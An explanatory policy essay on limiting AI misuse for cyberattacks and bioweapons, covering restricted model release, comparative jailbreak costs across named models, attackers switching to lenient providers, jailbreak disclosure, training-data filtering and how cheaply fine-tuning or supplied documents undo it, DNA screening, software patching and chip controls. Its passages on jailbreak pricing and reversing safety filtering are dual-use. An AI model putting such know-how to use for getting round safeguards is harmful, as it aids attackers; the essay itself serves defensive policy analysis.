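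A developer can also withhold its most capable model from the public, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.5-Cyber more cautiously than its predecessor, limiting it to a small group of "trusted defenders", according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present "a defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers have equally capable tools. That period lasted four or five months with Mythos 5.

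Limited release is the strongest of these safeguards while it lasts, because it doesn't depend on recognising a harmful request. It stops lone attackers and most criminals. But it also keeps the model from everyone else outside the chosen group, including small organisations that may need its help more than a large bank does.

Giving more defenders access also gives attackers more ways to get in. As an invented example, if each vetted organisation had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, through theft, bribery or carelessness, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. A developer with many vetted users should probably expect some lapses and keep monitoring.

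### What the weakest provider does to everyone else

The example of the 200 unskilled groups, whose chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.4% with the model, shows what one company's safeguards can achieve. If safeguards stop most of the groups and only 5% still get the model's help, the expected number of attacks falls from 0.8 to 0.23:

200 × (5% × 0.4% + 95% × 0.1%) = 0.23

The safeguards have removed almost all the risk the model added. But some of the groups will try another company's model. If 40% of the groups get equally good help by switching, the expected number rises to 0.44.

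| Share of groups that get help | Expected attacks | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40%, by switching models | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| None | 0.2 | 0 |

Once 40% of the groups can turn to the lenient company's model, the strict company can do very little more. Even if it made its own model impossible to misuse, those groups would still have the other one, and the figure would stay at 0.44. If the lenient company improved its safeguards so that only 10% of the groups got help from any model, the figure would fall to 0.26.

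This assumes the second model is just as useful. If it raised a group's chance to only 0.2%, the expected number of attacks would be 0.28 instead of 0.44. A lenient provider therefore does the most harm when its model is near the frontier. Strict safeguards still prevent some attacks if the model they protect is well ahead of the lenient provider's.

Some companies' models are much harder to jailbreak than others. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak they tried. They estimated that an attacker with their tools would have to spend at least $14,000 to find a reusable jailbreak for those models, but less than $300 to find one for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

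A lone attacker with under $1,000 could afford only the lower price. A gang with several hundred thousand dollars could afford both, but would have to weigh the cost against easier ways of making money. FAR.AI warns that these prices measure difficulty, not what an attacker would pay on a market, since most attackers don't have its tools. FAR.AI also left out some of the more powerful kinds of attack and didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate.

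According to FAR.AI's summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker refused by one model may give up, attract attention while trying others, or find one that complies. Strong safeguards at most companies can therefore help even if one company's are weak, because they give investigators more chances to notice an attacker trying different models.

An attacker who asks plain questions would not have to try many models to get an answer. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 95% of their hazardous questions, and that using six models raised the total only to 97.5%. In July they retested four leading closed models, which together answered about 60% of the questions. At least one of the other three also answered every question that Claude Opus 4.8 did. They recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer but not whether the answer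 was right, so an old model that answers everything may still be less useful than a new one that answers half.

A model that refuses plain requests may still be easy to jailbreak. Grok 4.20 came just below Anthropic's best models in the first round of Marshall and colleagues' test, and Weidener and Brkić rated it the best of 19 models at distinguishing safe prompts from risky ones. But its successor, Grok 4.5, was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's test. The versions differ, but a buyer who looked at only one of these rankings could badly misjudge the developer's safeguards. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them.

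Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a model should at least resist widely known jailbreaks used to get help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers can meet the standard with defences that their competitors have already described publicly and deployed, so a developer whose model fails could have done better. A model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require models to meet the standard before buying them.

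A minimum standard suits the problem in the example because it changes the behaviour of the weakest provider instead of asking more of the strongest. The companies' own policies work against this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, and found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, the most lenient one ends up setting the standard. But a minimum standard can't stop attackers from misusing a model they have already downloaded.

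### Warning other companies

Developers can share information to catch attackers who switch to another company's model after a ban. A developer that bans a gang can send other companies the network addresses, payment details and methods the gang used, and those companies can search their own records for the same traces. This would have been useful against the Chinese hackers who pooled accounts they held with three developers.

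Companies already share some warnings about attackers. Anthropic passed on technical traces after the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, but nobody has published a measure of how many attackers such warnings stop. An innocent customer could lose access to several services because one company made a mistake, so a company that receives a warning should check its own evidence before closing an account. Companies may also hesitate to share warnings for legal reasons, which Latta's proposed antitrust exemption would address.

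Developers also need to share news of weaknesses in their safeguards. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen when FAR.AI, which he leads, reports a jailbreak, but that they dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers with fewer contacts may not report a weakness at all, because looking for one can break the developer's rules.

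In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) says the scale takes account of how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The software industry has long used a similar scale to decide which security flaws to fix first. A common rating would make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious report, but it wouldn't require the company to fix anything.

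### What a state can get past

All of these safeguards are weakest against a state. An intelligence service can issue a real passport in a false name, set up a company with a plausible website and wait a year before asking for anything suspicious. It can recruit someone at an organisation that already has access. It can also employ experts to search for jailbreaks, and $14,000 is a trivial sum for a state.

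ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports a similar conclusion about biological weapons. Governments and companies may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme.

Monitoring is probably the most useful safeguard against a state, because it can reveal what the state is doing. Anthropic's records of Russian hackers and Chinese security offices contained their targets, tools and working methods, which the company could pass to victims and governments. If the company closes such accounts at once, it stops helping their users, but if it watches a little longer, it may identify more victims and more of the people involved.

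## What still works once an attacker has an unguarded model?

A developer cannot control a model on someone else's machine, so it can make the model less useful for harm only before publishing it. After that, defenders can only control the materials and computing power an attacker needs, fix the systems an attacker would break into, and catch the attacker.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge intact, so a little further training brings the answers back. "Unlearning" methods try to erase the knowledge from a finished model, but mostly hide it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that when outside testers attack protections added after training, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of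 examples.

The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

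The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about weapons-related biology and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with protections added after training.

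Pretraining data filtering is still cheap to undo for someone who already has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would cost less than $100. Getting the text may be harder. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and material useful to a weapon-maker would take more expertise to collect. But the people best able to collect it are trained biologists, who need the model's knowledge less.

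An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge without training the model, by giving it a document to read. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, reduced the benefit of the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could simply read it. An expert could, but a beginner may need the model to explain the paper and apply it.

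Later experiments left models knowing even less about the filtered subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, leaving the model equal to an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than these.

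Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring this model of about a billion parameters level with an unfiltered one, roughly twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But two million tokens is only roughly twenty books, and fine-tuning such a small model on them would take under a minute on one modern chip.

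*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for developers to avoid choosing between a safe model and a useful one. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters in which subjects such as virology and cybersecurity each had their own removable module. From one training run, a developer could publish the model without its virology module and keep the complete version for verified scientists. Removing a module protected against a small fine-tuning attack about as well as filtering did, though Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge.

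Filtering training data has worked worst in models built specially for biology, where it might matter a great deal. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, but no more than $80 of computing reversed almost all of the loss. Such models are small and easy to share. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis of 57 leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

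Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering seemed to have little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hacking is harder to filter than biology because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. For example, Moonshot tried to weaken K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but the model still took over test networks.

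Filtering would therefore slow lone novices most, and only until someone with machine-learning skills published a restored copy. Much of the harm would fall on honest biologists, whose open model would know less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering very large datasets is expensive and prone to mistakes. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection, warning that the methods that remove virology could also remove historical events, though only an organisation able to retrain a model from scratch could use them this way.

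Even so, a filter that takes 1% of the training budget and delays the least skilled attackers is probably worth having, though it may not be enough to justify publishing a particular model. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could do with it after fine-tuning. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI is the only developer of a frontier open-weight model to have reported testing for this before release.

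### Screening DNA orders

A group with perfect instructions for making a virus must still obtain the virus's genetic material, and one way is to order synthetic DNA from a company. Companies that screen orders use software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, these checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer used.

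Scientists showed the need for screening DNA orders in 2002, when they made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s and how the government gradually added guidance. A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of research funding, but relied heavily on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

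On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its earlier DNA screening policy with a stricter one, due to take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify the customer and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software by trying to fool it, and the software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

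The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

That threat doesn't deter buyers without federal funding. A private company, a hobbyist or a terrorist group with a front business can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

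*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; Wang, 2026) cites an article in *Science* in which scientists point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a bioterrorist could exploit the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, that it applies only in the United States, and that there are ways to alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part. Still, Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Esvelt says it will make misuse harder.

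Nobody has measured how many attackers screening would stop. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which companies didn't screen could simply order from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures that keep attackers uncertain.

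Reporting suspicious DNA orders to the FBI makes screening more valuable, because an attacker who fails once may be investigated before they can try again, whereas someone refused by a chatbot can open another account. Screening with reporting is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker or a small group. A radicalised researcher with a real university post might pass the customer check, but the sequence would still be flagged. A state can avoid screening by making its own DNA, and screening does nothing against chemical weapons or pathogens taken from nature or a laboratory freezer.

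The burden of screening DNA orders falls mainly on suppliers, on scientists whose legitimate orders take longer, and on universities' biosafety officers, whom Esvelt expects to have much more work. This burden is small compared with the possible harm, and the industry itself wants the rules to cover everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter in favour of a law requiring screening. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Under such a law, responsible suppliers would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by not screening.

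Congress hasn't passed a law requiring gene synthesis screening. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, would require it of every company that sells to American customers, along with audits and tests that try to fool the screening system, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In the House, H.R. 10197 has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI is already urging the next Congress to combine that bill with a Senate one, S. 3741. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that an American law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

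### Repairing software first

Hackers need little beyond a computer and a way in, so they don't depend on any equivalent of a DNA supplier. Defenders can instead use the months before a capability becomes public to find and close the ways in. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to do this. It began in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic itself also searched important open-source software for flaws.

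Finding software flaws has proved easier than checking and fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by November, of which 217 had a fix. Almost 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September.

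On those figures, fewer than 1% of the findings have led to a recorded repair. That share probably understates the project's value, because most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked. The 217 repairs would be nearly 4% of the 6,000 findings that Anthropic had reviewed by October. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the record covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, outsiders can't count that repair. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

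But the complaint about the burden on maintainers, the people who look after open-source software and are often volunteers, is harder to dismiss. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to work out which reports are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Checking false alarms leaves maintainers less time to fix real flaws, so paying people to check reports and make repairs would probably help more than producing more reports.

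Another approach is to shrink the attack surface, the parts of a program that an outsider can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude found 493 opportunities to do this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called shrinking the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". Removing an exposed feature protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, but inconveniences anyone who was using it.

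Fixing software flaws early works against every kind of attacker, because it removes flaws that any of them could use. States may lose the most from it, since each fix can eliminate an unknown flaw they were saving for an important target. Criminals more often rely on flaws that already have a fix, so they lose more when organisations install fixes faster. Neither measure protects a company whose employee gives away a password. A long list of unfixed flaws is also a target for theft until the fixes arrive.

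### Chips and cloud computing

Limits on computing power affect the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. The table gives rough costs, assuming chips rent for $4 to $5 an hour and run at 40% of their top speed during training.

| Task | Advanced chips needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10^26 operations | 32,000 for three months | $280 million |
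| Run a model the size of Kimi K3 | 24 | $120 an hour |
| Fine-tune the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* to restore the missing biology | 2 for five hours | $50 |

A government that controls chip exports might notice an order for 32,000 chips, but it has little chance of noticing 24, which any medium-sized company might rent. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much hardware and expertise to run that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. That is true of attackers who run the model themselves, but a gang willing to leave records can pay a hosting company for each request.

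The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed the limit. In January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department began considering, case by case, sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip it had previously kept out of China. Some members of Congress have tried to tighten the rules through the annual defence bill. In 2025, the Senate's version would have required chip companies to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators dropped that provision from the final law.

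A rule of that kind would slow Chinese developers. It would affect criminals and terrorists only indirectly, by delaying the next strong model that a Chinese company publishes, and nobody knows how long that delay would be. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro despite export controls, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 even though the Commerce Department had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Both might have released stronger models sooner with more chips. The controls cost American chip makers sales and give China a reason to build up its own industry.

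Controls can also limit how much a state does with the models it has. A security service that wants AI agents to search thousands of networks around the clock needs far more computing power than one gang does, and has to compete for it with its own country's companies. A shortage of chips could therefore restrict the scale of spying, though a government can give its own agencies priority.

A company that can't buy chips can often rent them in another country. The export rules mainly cover shipments of hardware, so in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to chips used over the internet. In 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. A Senate bill later that year, S. 5616, would have required much the same.

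Identity checks on cloud customers, like export controls, work better against large training runs than against small rentals. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for months is conspicuous, and a cloud company can reasonably ask who is paying for it. A customer who rents three servers for a weekend looks like thousands of others. Checking everyone's identity would at least give the police a name or a forged document to investigate after an attack. But it would also burden every small business that rents a server, and customers who objected could move to a foreign provider.

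### Policing, sanctions and deterrence

Police can catch someone misusing a model without having access to the model. Extortionists have to collect and launder money, bombers have to buy chemicals, and both may talk to people who inform on them. In the EU, shops have 24 hours to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals used in explosives. Terrorists do carry out bombings, and a rule like this can expose a bomber who has planned everything with a private model.

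Police have had some success against ransomware. In February 2024 forces from ten countries took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group, and three months later the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on its alleged leader. Ransom payments worldwide fell by about a third that year, to roughly $814 million, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Police action was only part of the reason. More victims were also refusing to pay, which sanctions encourage because an American company that pays a sanctioned group may be breaking the law.

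These measures work less well against criminals who live where the police won't arrest them. LockBit's alleged leader is Russian, and Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. When police break up a group, its members can join another, and cheaper AI labour may help them rebuild faster. Police operations still waste criminals' time and money and make them trust one another less, which no safeguard on a model can do.

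Sanctions have a mixed record against states. North Korea has been under severe sanctions for years, and they are part of the reason it sends workers abroad under false names and steals cryptocurrency. Employers may do more than sanctions to stop these workers by meeting applicants in person or checking where a company laptop is being used.

Victims can deter a state only if they know who attacked them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution of biological attacks as a form of deterrence. Open models make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Anthropic could describe the Russian hackers' methods in detail because the hackers had used Claude. If they had run Kimi on their own machines, investigators would have had only the traces left in victims' networks. Those traces are often enough for an intelligence agency to identify a group, though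 perhaps not to persuade the public.

The best remaining defence against attackers whom punishment doesn't deter is to limit the damage their attacks do. Gronvall considers DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also save lives in a natural epidemic. Similarly, good backups let a hospital attacked with ransomware restore its files without paying the gang, whichever model the gang used.
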